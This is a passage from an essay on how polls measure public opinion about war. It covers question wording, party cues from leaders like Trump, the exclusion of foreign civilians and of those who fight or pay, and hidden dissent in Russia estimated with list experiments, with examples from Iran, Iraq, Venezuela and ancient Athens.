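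Leaving out the undecided makes a trend easier to read, but a government should want to know how many there are. In the war's first days, almost three in ten Americans had no settled view. Pollsters who ask everyone to pick a side count many of these people as supporters or opponents. If Zaller is right, their choice depends on what happens to be on their minds when they answer.

The answers a survey offers can also change how people who do have a view appear to judge a war. In the same week of March, Pew and YouGov each asked how the war was going, on a five-point scale. Pew's middle answer was "somewhat well", and 54% chose that or something better. YouGov's middle answer was "neither well nor badly". 28% chose a better answer than that, and 45% chose a worse one. Politicians on either side could have cited a survey that seemed to support them. The war and the public's values can't have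 changed much in a few days, but the firms' samples and exact wording also differed, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

### What the question tells people

A pollster can properly test the effect of wording by randomly assigning people in the same survey to different versions of a question. A large gap between the groups then almost certainly comes from the wording. Asking the same people twice, with something added the second time, is less reliable because they may react to being asked again. Comparing separate polls is even less reliable because the dates, samples and answer options may also differ.

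| Change in the question | Result | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, January 2003: adds that thousands of American troops might be casualties | 68% favour war without it, 43% with it | Separate groups in one survey |
| Iran, June 2025: adds that the strikes hit only nuclear sites | Support rises among Republicans, Democrats and independents | Same people, asked again |
| Iran, April 2026: adds that a deal might leave Iran its enriched uranium | 70% want a quick deal, 35% want one on these terms | Same people, asked a follow-up |
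| Iran, March 2026: three questions about approval by Congress | 62%, 59% and 51% in favour | Three separate polls |
| Iran, March and April 2026: "military action" or "war" | 40% to 50% support, against 31% to 34% | Separate polls in different weeks |

Only the Iraq comparison has the form of a randomised test. The evidence about the word "war" is the weakest. As Ramsay and Gallagher note, only YouGov used the word in a regular question about support, and by then the fighting had gone on for more than five weeks. The table's results for "military action" come from the first ten days, when support was higher anyway. Polls taken closer together allow a fairer comparison. YouGov found 35% support for "attacks on Iran" in mid-March and 34% for "the war with Iran" three weeks later. Reuters/Ipsos found 35% for "military strikes" at the end of March. The word "war" may have lowered support by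 a few points, but these polls can't separate its effect from that of time.

The questions about Congress differed in substance as well as wording. The 62% came from a CNN question about congressional approval for any further military action. A week later, Quinnipiac asked whether Trump should have obtained approval before attacking, and 59% said yes. Over the same days, a poll sponsored by the Institute for Middle East Understanding, an advocacy group, asked about a war powers resolution. Respondents were told that Congress had not authorised the war, and that the resolution would restrict further action and require the removal of troops sent to fight Iran. In that poll, 51% supported the resolution and 44% opposed it.

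Because the last two polls ran on the same days, events can't explain the eight-point gap between them. Ramsay and Gallagher suggest that the longer question reminded people how hard it is to stop a war already under way. People may also have had a consistent view that the shorter questions did not capture. Someone could believe that Trump should have asked Congress first and still not want Congress to order the troops home in the middle of the fighting. All three questions drew majority support, so an AI following a simple majority would have reached a similar conclusion each time. If the AI had required 60% support, only CNN's question would have met the threshold.

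The June 2025 survey measured support for an attack before and after people were told its target. The Tyson Group, a polling firm, interviewed 1,027 voters online a few days after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, eight months before the larger war. Most Republicans approved of the bombing, while most Democrats and independents did not, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. The pollsters then told respondents that the strikes had targeted only Iran's uranium enrichment, and support rose in all three groups. The firm's head, Ryan Tyson, concluded that support grows when voters understand the strategic reason for the strikes.

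That may be part of the explanation, since someone who feared attacks on Iranian cities had reason to feel reassured. But the survey had no comparison group that answered twice without the extra information, and some respondents may have taken the added information as a hint to reconsider. Tyson also chose which fact to add. In the same survey, 75% of voters thought the conflict could still grow into a wider war, and 46% thought an Iranian attack on American soil was likely. If he had reminded people of those dangers before asking again, support might have fallen. Tyson had recently worked for Elon Musk's political committee when it backed Trump's re-election, which is some reason to ask why he chose that fact, though not a reason to reject the figures.

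The April 2026 question about a deal worked in the opposite direction. CBS and YouGov first asked whether the United States should make a deal to end the war as quickly as possible, and 70% said yes. They then asked everyone except the 10% who had said no whether they would favour a deal that did not require Iran to give up its enriched uranium. Of the full sample, 35% said yes, 24% said no and 30% were unsure. The follow-up named a specific concession, and many who wanted a quick deal were not certain they would accept it. An AI that took the 70% as permission to accept any terms would have gone well beyond what those people had agreed to.

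### When a change in wording is a defect

One test of whether a wording effect is a fault in the measurement is whether people would want to change an answer after seeing both versions of the question together. People who support "military action" but oppose "the war", when both terms mean the same bombing, would probably want to change one of their answers, so that effect is clearly a fault. The effect is not clearly a fault when someone favours a war until the question mentions thousands of casualties, because that person would probably stand by both answers.

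The June 2025 survey falls between these cases. The target of a strike is relevant to whether it was justified, so people had good reason to revise their answers. But one helpful fact, chosen by the pollster, may give a less accurate picture than several facts that point in different directions. Extra information does not always change people's opinions, as Berinsky's experiment with the Iraq death toll showed.

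Sometimes facts, values and measurement all change together, and the available polls can't separate their effects. In mid-March 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found that 66% of Americans wanted to end the country's involvement in Iran quickly, even without achieving all its goals. At the end of April, ABC News and the Washington Post found that only 48% wanted a peace deal if it meant worse terms for the United States. Americans may have become a little less willing to compromise, but the bombing had also given way to a ceasefire, so waiting for a better deal did less harm. The other choice in the March question was to keep fighting for an extended period, while in April it was to push for better terms even if that meant resuming military action. Ramsay and Gallagher think people found "a worse deal" harder to accept than falling short of some goals, and a return to fighting easier to accept than a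 long war without a break.

### Ending the war or expanding it

There was little time for facts or values to change between two polls taken within days of each other in November 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey completed on 9 November, 71% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the conflict, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Poll shows most Americans want US-Iran war to end*. In *Most Don't Think Iran War Made World Safer*, Rasmussen Reports found that 68% of likely voters surveyed between 10 and 12 November approved of ending military action. The two firms asked different questions of different groups, one before people had time to absorb Trump's announcement and the other just after it. They got nearly the same answer, so the majority for ending the war is unlikely to have depended on a particular choice of words.

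However, the Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), which also took place in the days after the midterm elections, found that a majority favoured expanding limited military operations against Iran. The public was divided over the action so far, and approval of it had fallen in recent months. If this survey and the Reuters/Ipsos one describe the same public, more than 21% of Americans must hold both views, since 71% are in one group and over 50% are in the other.

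Those people need not be confused, since a person could want the present war to end and still support limited strikes if Iran tried to build a bomb. Most Americans in the Reagan survey said that preventing a nuclear-armed Iran mattered to the United States. Similarly, 56% of voters in the Tyson survey in June 2025 agreed that military force was justified to stop a nuclear Iran. But an AI adviser with only the Reuters/Ipsos result would press for a settlement, while one with only the Reagan result could start planning more strikes. A pollster would have to offer both options to the same people, and say what Iran would have to do before the bombing resumed, to learn which the public would prefer.

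## How far do political leaders determine what the public thinks of a war?

On 21 June 2025, Trump announced that American bombers had struck three nuclear sites in Iran. YouGov was partway through a poll asking whether the United States should bomb Iran's nuclear facilities, and 37% of the 1,590 respondents had started it before the announcement. Among Republicans, 34% of those who started before the announcement supported bombing, compared with 70% of those who started after it. Among Democrats, the figures were 16% and 5%, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump net approval hits lowest point of second term* reports.

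Voters in both parties heard the same news, but their opinions moved in opposite directions. If people had only been reacting to a successful raid, support should have risen a little among Democrats too. The split looks more like a response to cues from political leaders. Alexander Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed a set of experiments and found that when a party backs a policy, support rises among its own voters and falls among the other party's.

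### Polls interrupted by an attack

The early and late groups contained different people, so the 36-point gap among Republicans doesn't show that 36% of them changed their minds. People who answer an online survey on its first day may differ from those who wait, and YouGov reports no check that the groups matched. If Republicans made up about a third of each group, roughly 190 answered before the announcement and 320 after it, so chance could produce a gap of about eight points but not 36.

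Other polls also make it unlikely that the gap came mainly from differences between the groups. In a YouGov survey taken within a day of the attack, 68% of Republicans approved of the bombing. In an earlier poll, only 23% of Republicans had favoured US military involvement in the conflict between Israel and Iran, and 53% had opposed it.

Trump's decision seems to have given many Republicans an opinion and reversed the opinion of a smaller number. After the announcement, the share of Republicans who were unsure about bombing fell from 34% to 13%, which accounts for 21 points of the 36-point rise in support. The other 15 points came from a fall in opposition, from about 32% to 17%.

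The change in the whole public was much smaller. Assuming that Republicans, Democrats and independents each make up a third of it, the figures work out as follows:

| Support for bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, June 2025 | Before the announcement | After the announcement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 34% | 70% | +36 |
| Democrats | 16% | 5% | −11 |
| Independents | 11% | 25% | +14 |
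| Average of the three groups | 20% | 33% | +13 |

If independents had not moved, the total would have risen by only about 8 points, because the Democratic fall would have cancelled almost a third of the Republican rise. An adviser who saw only the total would have noticed a modest increase and missed that Republican support had doubled. The table also shows that Trump still lacked majority support for bombing after the announcement.

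When the larger war began in 2026, support rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats and independents, so the overall level changed little. In the week before the attack, YouGov found that 29% of Americans supported using force to overthrow Iran's leader. Just afterwards, it found that 32% supported using force to overthrow the government. Net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans, but fell from −52 to −64 among Democrats and from −17 to −27 among independents. The slight change of wording may explain some of this, though it is hard to see why it would push the parties apart.

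### Venezuela and the effect of success

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Republican support for overthrowing Maduro rose from 44% in late December to 66% in a poll that was under way when Trump announced the attack (YouGov, 2026), and to 78% a week later (YouGov, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) asked a different question and got a similar result, with 69% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats approving of using force to remove Maduro.

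Here the comparison between early and late respondents is weaker than in June 2025. Only 19% of the sample began the survey before the announcement, and YouGov warns that they differed from later respondents in politics and demographics. Support among all Americans was 21% in December, 27% in the early group, 34% in the late group and 40% a week later. Only seven points of that 19-point rise came between the early and late groups, and some of the seven may reflect differences in who was in each group rather than the effect of the announcement.

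Republican support had also been growing for months. Axios' *In dramatic shift, Republicans embrace Trump's Venezuela mission* (2026) reports that about three in ten Republicans supported military action against Venezuela in the autumn of 2025. By late December, 43% supported an invasion. A leader can prepare supporters for a war by talking about it beforehand, so comparing opinion in the days before and after an attack may understate the president's influence. The comparison may also overstate his influence, because a raid that has already captured its target is easier to support than one that might fail.

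The Democratic figures help separate these explanations. In January, Democrats and independents became slightly more favourable to overthrowing Maduro, which suggests the quick result impressed some people who did not trust Trump. In June 2025, independents became more favourable and Democrats less favourable. Success and party loyalty probably both mattered in each case, but polls taken around a single event can't measure how much each contributed.

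The polls also can't show that people heard about the president's position before they adopted it. But in YouGov's survey after the June strikes, 85% of Republicans who had heard a lot about the bombing approved of it, compared with 68% of those who had heard a little and 42% of those who had heard nothing. This fits Zaller's claim that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Republicans who follow the news closely may also have been more supportive of bombing Iran from the start.

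### Experiments with endorsements

Researchers can isolate the effect of an endorsement by giving people the same information and changing only who is said to believe it. Guisinger and Saunders did this for nine foreign policy issues in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, using a 2012 survey of about 2,000 Americans. One issue was whether the United States should launch an airstrike against Iran's nuclear programme. The survey randomly assigned some respondents to a control group, which read only a basic description of the issue. Other respondents also read that many national security experts opposed a strike, and the survey randomly varied whether it called them Democratic experts, Republican experts or just experts.

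In the control group, 58% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats supported a strike. The messages changed those figures by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Experts said to oppose a strike | Change in Republican support for a strike | Change in Democratic support for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with no stated party | −7 | +1 |
| Democratic experts | −2 | +2 |
| Republican experts | −14 | −1 |

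Only the 14-point fall in support, among Republicans who heard the argument from their own side, was statistically significant. More than half of that fall came from people who moved to "don't know" rather than to opposing the strike. So a party cue can reduce support for force as well as increase it.

Party mattered much less on issues that had not yet divided the parties. Most respondents in both parties wanted to retaliate against China for manipulating its currency. Support for leaving policy unchanged was 12 to 23 percentage points higher among those who read that economists favoured it, and the economists' party made little difference to Republicans. Guisinger and Saunders conclude that people listen to almost anyone on a question that is new to them, but mainly to their own side once the parties have taken positions.

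A proposed intervention in Syria fits this account less well. The parties barely differed on it, so any expert should have persuaded people, but the largest increase in support for intervening was nine points, among Democrats who read about experts with no stated party. The researchers repeated the experiment in late August 2013, when American airstrikes seemed imminent, and the messages had almost no effect. Guisinger and Saunders suspect that people in both parties were tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan.

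In *Shot by the Messenger*, Baum and Groeling (2008) tested how praise and criticism from members of Congress affect opinion of a president. They showed 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a news video about domestic spying and a written report about the Iraq war. The politicians in these reports were either Democrats or Republicans, and either praised or criticised Bush. Republican students who saw Republicans praise Bush were about 22 percentage points less likely to disapprove of his handling of national security than those who saw Republicans criticise him. Democratic students who saw Democrats praise him were 16 points less likely to disapprove than those who saw Democrats criticise him. Whether the other party's politicians praised or criticised Bush made no significant difference to either group.

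These effects are large, but they measure approval of a president, not support for a war. Every group in the experiment saw either praise or criticism, so it can't show whether the praise helped Bush or the criticism hurt him. Only about a fifth of the students were Republicans. Few Democrats would praise Bush on camera, so the researchers passed off a Republican senator's remarks as a Democrat's.

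An experiment by Berinsky, summarised in John Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011), comes closer to a decision about war. Berinsky asked 4,019 adults about a hypothetical intervention in South Korea. Support was 12 to 22 points higher when respondents read that both parties favoured it than when they read that both opposed it. Changing the reasons for the intervention and the likely casualties changed support by 5 to 12 points.

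Party leaders' positions influenced respondents more than the substance of the decision did, but perhaps because respondents were told so little about the substance. Berinsky gave them one to three sentences about reasons and casualties. In Bullock's own experiments, on health care, respondents read ten paragraphs about a proposal. Whether it expanded or cut benefits then moved their attitudes by 21 to 28 points, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by 9 to 11. People may also find health care easier to judge for themselves than a war in Korea. In the first days of a real war, the amount most people know is closer to what Berinsky told his respondents than to what Bullock told his.

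Outside an experiment, people also see endorsements alongside everything else in a news story. The political scientist Rasmus Skytte took 70 real articles about political proposals, made versions with and without the parties' positions, and tested them on 12,177 Americans. The parties' positions had mostly modest effects. The articles covered political proposals in general, and a president who orders an attack gets far more attention than the author of a bill, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every statement by a senator moves opinion by ten or twenty points.

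### Where the facts come from

Leaders also influence opinion by telling people what is happening. Steven Kull, Clay Ramsay and Evan Lewis (2003), in *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, examined three false beliefs common in the months after the invasion: that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that it had found clear evidence that Hussein was working closely with al-Qaeda, and that world opinion favoured the war. Sixty percent of Americans held at least one of them. Support for the war was 23% among people who held none, 53% among those who held one, 78% among those who held two and 86% among those who held all three.

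People who already backed the war had a motive to believe that it had turned out well, so those figures may not simply show the effect of misinformation, and correcting the beliefs might not have brought support down towards 23%. Jacobson's finding that party outweighed beliefs about the weapons supports this interpretation. The influence probably ran in both directions. The government's claims gave some people a reason to support the war, and gave others a way to defend a choice they had made out of loyalty.

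The same pattern appeared within a day of the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Trump had called the attack "very successful", and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that it had reduced Iran's capacity to make nuclear weapons by a lot, compared with 17% of Democrats. The public could not yet know how much damage the strikes had done, so respondents had to decide whether to believe the president, and they mostly did so by party.

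Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the purpose of the Venezuela raid. In YouGov's poll, 67% of Republicans but 13% of Democrats said the United States had acted to stop drug trafficking. More Democrats than Republicans named oil (75% to 48%), and 54% of Democrats thought the government wanted to distract people from problems at home. An AI that tried to correct for ignorance by looking only at informed respondents would have to decide which of these beliefs count as informed.

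### Where leaders failed to carry the public

Americans do not always unite or divide over a war when their leaders do. In July 2014, Israel responded to rocket fire from Gaza with airstrikes and then a ground invasion. The US Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, and prominent politicians in both parties defended Israel. Voters still split by party, which we would not expect if they simply followed their leaders. Kertzer and Zeitzoff's *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* cites a Gallup poll from that month in which 65% of Republicans called Israel's actions justified. Among Democrats, 31% called them justified and 47% called them unjustified.

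Kertzer and Zeitzoff argue that people know little about foreign affairs but do have principles, and that they take cues from anyone they trust, including one another. In five survey experiments between 2014 and 2016, they found that people's views on foreign policy depended partly on what other ordinary citizens thought. If people take cues from each other, publishing the results of one poll will influence how some of them answer the next, which is a problem for any system that collects and publishes public opinion.

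The Gaza polls are weaker evidence than they look, because prominent people other than Washington politicians were also talking about the war. The same problem arises with Iraq, where Hayes and Guardino attribute the opposition of some Democrats and independents to foreign critics of the invasion. The Monkey Cage's *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy* argues that this changes only the details of the Iraq case, since these voters were still taking cues from leaders, although they had chosen foreign ones.

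That reply saves the theory but weakens it. A president can influence what his own party's politicians say, and perhaps put pressure on the opposition, but he has much less control over what foreign leaders such as the president of France say. If voters are free to choose which leaders to follow, no single leader determines their opinion, and their choice must depend on something they already believe.

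Republican opinion in June 2025 offers some evidence of such beliefs. Over the whole of a YouGov poll, 75% of Republicans who said the United States should take an active part in world affairs supported bombing Iran, compared with 35% of those who said it should stay out. Trump's announcement shifted opinion in both groups, but those who favoured an active role were about twice as likely to support the bombing both before and after it.

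Trump's influence also did not extend to some of his own plans. After the raid on Venezuela, he said that the United States would "run" the country. Only 15% of Americans told YouGov that it should do so for the next few years, and Republicans were evenly divided. Pew Research Center found that 18% of Americans favoured sending ground troops and 64% opposed it. Many people who approved of the raid once it was over were unwilling to support further involvement.

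The war with Iran shows the limit most clearly. By early October 2026, 33% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of it and 65% disapproved (Hartig 2026, *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular*). Party arithmetic helps explain why a president with loyal supporters can be so far from a majority. If Republicans, Democrats and independents are each a third of the public, and 80% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats back a war, then 60% of independents must back it for total support to reach half. Support among independents was far below that in June 2025 and in the first week of the 2026 war. Bush got his majority in 2003 partly because Democratic leaders opposed the war so little. When the other party opposes a war from the start, each appeal a president makes may drive away some of the people he needs.

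Even a president's loyal supporters can turn against his handling of a war. Greene (2026), in *Why a Growing Number of Republicans Are Breaking With Trump on Iran*, reports that Republican voters' approval of Trump's handling of the war had fallen by double digits by September. Over the same period, more Republican candidates called for an end to the war, and some House Republicans helped pass a war powers resolution. Fighting had resumed, and the war was costing Americans money. The candidates may have encouraged voters to give up on the war, as Baum and Groeling's experiment would suggest, since criticism from a president's own party did the most damage. But the public may also have led the politicians, because candidates facing a November election had good reason to follow voters who had already given up on the war.

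### A shortcut or an echo

Following a leader can be a sensible way to form an opinion. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary Republican who gave two different answers about Iraq in 2003, is deciding in June 2025 whether bombing Iran is a good idea. She can't find out how close Iran is to building a nuclear weapon. In YouGov's poll that month, 28% of Americans thought Iran already had one, though there was no known evidence that it did. The president has intelligence briefings and she doesn't, so relying on him could improve her answer, but only if he wants broadly what she wants and would tell her when the facts were against him.

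A president defending his own war has the most trouble meeting the last condition. He would probably call the war a success whether it was going well or badly, so Ruth learns little when he does. A Republican who criticises him, or a Democrat who praises him, takes a political risk and has less reason to say it unless it is true. Independents in Baum and Groeling's experiment seem to have reasoned this way. They were about 14 points less likely to disapprove of Bush after seeing Democrats praise him than after seeing Republicans criticise him. The more predictable messages, Republican praise and Democratic criticism, produced no significant difference.

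People also discount a leader whose motives they distrust. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, ran three experiments in which some respondents learned that a party had taken its position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. These respondents were significantly less likely to follow the party. Voters can judge even their own side's leaders critically when they know what those leaders stand to gain, but at the start of a war they often don't know.

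Even when Ruth is right to trust the president, her answer is a poor guide for anyone advising him. He wants to know whether the public thinks he should bomb Iran, and she thinks he should because he has decided to. An AI that reported her support as a separate reason for the strike would count his judgment twice. This can happen even if Ruth is sensible and well informed. The adviser only has to ask her after the president has spoken and then treat her answer as if she had reached it without him.

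People's views can also follow a leader's on the rules that are meant to restrain him. In late December 2025, 58% of Republicans said that Trump should get authorisation from Congress before using force in Venezuela. After the raid, only 21% said that he should have. The question had changed from what he should do to what he should have done, and some people may have seen no point in objecting to an operation that had worked. But an AI instructed to respect citizens' views on the limits of presidential power would have found that most Republicans favoured this limit before Trump crossed it and few did afterwards.

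Asking people about a war before their leader takes a position keeps that position from shaping their answers, but many may not have an opinion yet. Before Trump's announcement in June 2025, a third of Republicans did not know whether they wanted to bomb Iran. Their uncertainty probably reflected their own judgment better than the support that replaced it, but it would have given an adviser little guidance.

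## Who is counted, who bears the cost, and who dares to answer?

Polling Americans about Iran before Trump spoke would have kept his influence out of their answers, but it would still have left out everyone in Iran. Even an accurately measured majority can be a poor guide if the poll excludes the people a war would kill. Those polled may not have to fight in the war or pay for it, and some may be afraid to say what they think.

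### The people under the bombs

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship in response to economic sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to march on Tehran, which might kill 20,000 of them, or bomb the Iranian city of Mashhad to try to force a surrender. Some respondents read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, others that it would kill two million, and others that a conventional strike would kill 100,000.

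The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67% preferred the conventional strike to the invasion, and about 56% preferred the nuclear strike that would kill the same number. 60% approved of that nuclear strike, so a few respondents seem to have accepted it without preferring it. Sagan told a Harvard audience that approval was still almost 60% when civilian deaths rose twentyfold to two million, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). The difference in approval was not statistically significant.

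Other polls had suggested that Americans were turning against nuclear weapons. Approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85% in August 1945 to 46% in 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Westberg's commentary on the study, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, cites a 2010 survey in which 57% said the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and 20% said it should never use them. Together, 77% opposed using them first, yet a majority in the study approved of a nuclear first strike on Mashhad.

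This contradiction is a measurement problem. Sagan and Valentino trusted the scenario more because, unlike the earlier polls, it made people choose between the lives of American soldiers and those of foreign civilians. But the scenario allowed only two ways to continue the war and told people roughly how many deaths each would cause, which no president would know. Someone who saw the general question and the scenario side by side might well want to change one of their answers.

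However, better wording would not give anyone in Mashhad a say, because they are not among those entitled to answer. In the version with two million deaths, Iranians make up 99% of the people whose lives depend on the choice, but none of the respondents are Iranian.

Some citizens consider foreigners' interests when they answer national polls, but their sympathy is selective. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024), in *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, asked 300 Americans to consider pairs of invented wars, each between an American ally and an adversary. Raising civilian casualties in the ally from none to 100,000 made people about 40 percentage points more likely to support sending it more aid. Civilian casualties in the adversary had no significant effect.

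The experiment had only 300 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the adversary's civilians had been harmed by an ally's forces, not American ones. Kraitzman and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which foreign civilian casualties increased calls for withdrawal when American troops were fighting. Americans may therefore care about civilians on the other side until protecting them seems to put American soldiers at risk, as it did in the Mashhad story. Stanford News reports that a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike held the Iranian people partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government.

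Sympathy can also increase support for taking part in a war. In another of the experiments, some Americans read that Russia's invasion had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, while others read a vague paragraph about the conflict. The first group was more supportive of American help for Ukraine, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. An AI that relied on Americans to speak for foreign civilians would therefore receive the most input about those Americans already sympathised with.

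### Who fights and who pays

Few of the Americans surveyed about Mashhad would have had to march on Tehran either. The United States has had no draft since 1973, so most people can support a war without expecting to fight in it.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a draft would lower public support for a war, by making the sacrifices more obvious, or raise it, by showing that the government thinks the war is important. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, tested this with a survey experiment and found that conscription lowers support, mainly because people worry about how it would affect them. They got the same result in several settings.

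The effect differs by party. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea. The prospect of a draft significantly reduced support among Democrats, though by less if the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally. Republicans' support didn't change with the prospect of a draft. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain this, since a draft would take Republicans' sons too.

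The Vietnam draft lottery provided a test outside a survey. On 1 December 1969, officials drew birth dates at random and gave each one a number from 1 to 366. The army called up men with low numbers first and eventually reached number 195. Because the draw was random, men with low and high numbers should have been similar in other respects, so a later difference in their politics probably came from the draft.

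*Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used interviews with people who left high school in 1965, held before and after the draft lottery. Men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic. They still had a lower opinion of the war in 1982 and 1997, according to The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal*.

These results come from only 260 men, and the effect appeared only among those who had been on course for college. The supplement to *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger, 2024) summarizes other studies of the lottery, and their findings conflict. Students at greater risk of being drafted were more likely to want a rapid withdrawal from Vietnam at three universities in Illinois, but less likely to want one at Northwestern University. A study of 675 men in 2014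 and 2016 found no lasting effect on their political attitudes. The lottery probably changed some men's views of the war, but it is not clear how many or for how long.

If drafts make the public warier of war, we might expect countries with drafts to start fewer conflicts. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) looked for this pattern in 177 countries between 1816 and 2011 and did not find it. Conscription was, if anything, associated with starting more conflicts. That doesn't show that drafts cause wars, because a country with dangerous neighbours has reason both to conscript soldiers and to fight.

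Margulies also points out that a draft may reach too few people to restrain a government. Denmark conscripts only about 6.5% of the men in each age group, and more than 57% of eligible American men legally avoided service during the Vietnam War. Henderson and Seagren (2014), in *Would conscription reduce support for war?*, add that people at risk of being drafted have little reason to campaign for peace. A student who joins a protest barely affects whether the war happens, and he benefits from peace even if he stays at home, whereas getting a deferment keeps him safe whatever the government does.

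Taxes can affect far more people than a draft. In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) described hypothetical wars to people in the United States and Britain, and varied whether the government would borrow or raise taxes to pay for them. According to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, more than 5,000 people took part, and support was 11% lower on average when taxes paid for the war. The result held across countries, political parties and types of war. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Episode 15* (2018), Kreps put the difference at about 16% and said that a drop from 50% support to 35%, for example, would leave a leader in a much weaker position.

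Some of the drop may reflect a dislike of taxes rather than doubts about the war. When the researchers asked Americans why they opposed a war tax, some replied by asking whether walking or breathing would be taxed next. A fairer test would also measure whether support for something people like, such as a hospital, drops as much when it requires a new tax. Still, a government that borrows for a war has to repay the money eventually, so leaving the cost out of the question makes the war look cheaper than it would be.

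A poll about a war is flawed if it leaves out the burdens the war would impose, and the pollster can correct this by stating them. But naming a burden that respondents won't actually face may not help. If a government plans to use volunteers, asking people how they would feel about the war under a draft measures their view of a different policy. People who might be drafted may also give too much weight to their own safety, while those who are safe may give too little to the safety of others.

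Telling people what burdens a war will bring also can't help when those who will bear them have no say or are outnumbered. Children will repay part of what a government borrows for a war today, but they are too young to vote or take part in most polls, which is a problem of standing. Soldiers can vote, but they are few. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in a poll would have to fight and all 50 oppose the war, while 600 of the other 950 support it. The poll would show 60% support. Everyone was counted and answered honestly, so the result comes from weighting their answers equally, which is a matter of aggregation.

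### When an honest answer is dangerous

People in Russia who oppose the war in Ukraine have reason not to tell a pollster. *Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war* (Chapkovski and Zakharov, 2022) points out that the state has threatened them with enormous fines and up to 15 years in prison. *Preference falsification* means stating a view one doesn't hold because one's true view is risky or unwelcome. It is a measurement problem, because the pollster has reached the right people but recorded answers that don't reflect their views.

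Researchers can estimate how common it is with a list experiment, which lets people express a view without revealing it individually. Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups. Each person in the first group sees three statements unrelated to the war and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those three statements and a fourth, "I support the war".

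| Invented example | Three statements | Same three, plus the war |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total number of agreements | 1,200 | 1,750 |
| Average per person | 1.20 | 1.75 |

Because the groups are random, the first three statements should produce about 1,200 agreements in each. The other 550 agreements in the second group must then come from people who support the war, so support is about 55%. If 70% say yes when the pollster asks directly, about 15% of the public probably claim to support the war but don't. Nobody can tell who they are, because a person who answers "two" might or might not have counted the war.

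This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about 0.8, the margin of error in this example is about seven percentage points either way, compared with about three for a direct question to 1,000 people.

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, ran an experiment of this kind on 4 April 2022, less than six weeks into the full-scale invasion. They recruited 3,000 Russians through Toloka, a website that pays people for small tasks. The first three items were monthly payments to poor families, legalising same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. The fourth was "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". They repeated the comparison on different data in a published article, *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022).

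| Russians surveyed in 2022 | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from the list |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 68% | 53% |
| First experiment, people less willing to take risks | 66% | 46% |
| First experiment, adjusted for age, sex and education | 71% | 61% |
| Published article, different data | 71% | 61% |

Fear seems to explain part of the gap, since it was 20 points among cautious people and very small among those more willing to take risks. Conformity may explain some of the rest. In a later experiment, 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but their support as measured by the list was about the same as other people's. Chapkovski and Schaub think some respondents gave the answer they believed was socially acceptable.

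Some opponents of the war may still have hidden their views. A person who agrees with nothing on the list has to answer "none", which reveals that they don't support the war. A frightened person might count the war to be safe, which would make the list overstate support. People may also lose track and undercount when a list is longer, which would make it understate support. Researchers can check for undercounting by adding a harmless fourth item whose popularity they already know. The method also can't reach people who are too frightened to take the survey at all.

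Toloka's users are younger, better educated and more urban than Russians overall. Chapkovski and Schaub doubt that adjusting for age, sex and education fully corrects for this, so neither 53% nor 61% is a reliable figure for the whole country. The gap between the two ways of asking is better evidence, because it appeared in both sets of data. An adviser who relied on the direct question would have overestimated support. But estimated private support was above half in both experiments, so an adviser who assumed that Russians secretly opposed the war would probably have been wrong too.

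People can hide their views even where the law allows them to speak. In 415 BC the citizens of democratic Athens voted by show of hands on whether to send a fleet to conquer Sicily. The historian Thucydides writes that the general Nicias tried to dissuade them by describing how large a force the expedition would need, but this made them keener. The few who disagreed kept quiet because they feared that raising a hand against it would make them look unpatriotic. Two years later, the Sicilians and their allies destroyed almost the entire force.

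Thucydides was in exile at the time of the vote and knew how the expedition had ended when he wrote about it, so he can't tell us how many people stayed silent. By his account they were a minority, and a secret ballot might have produced the same decision. But it would have shown the other citizens that some of their neighbours had doubts.

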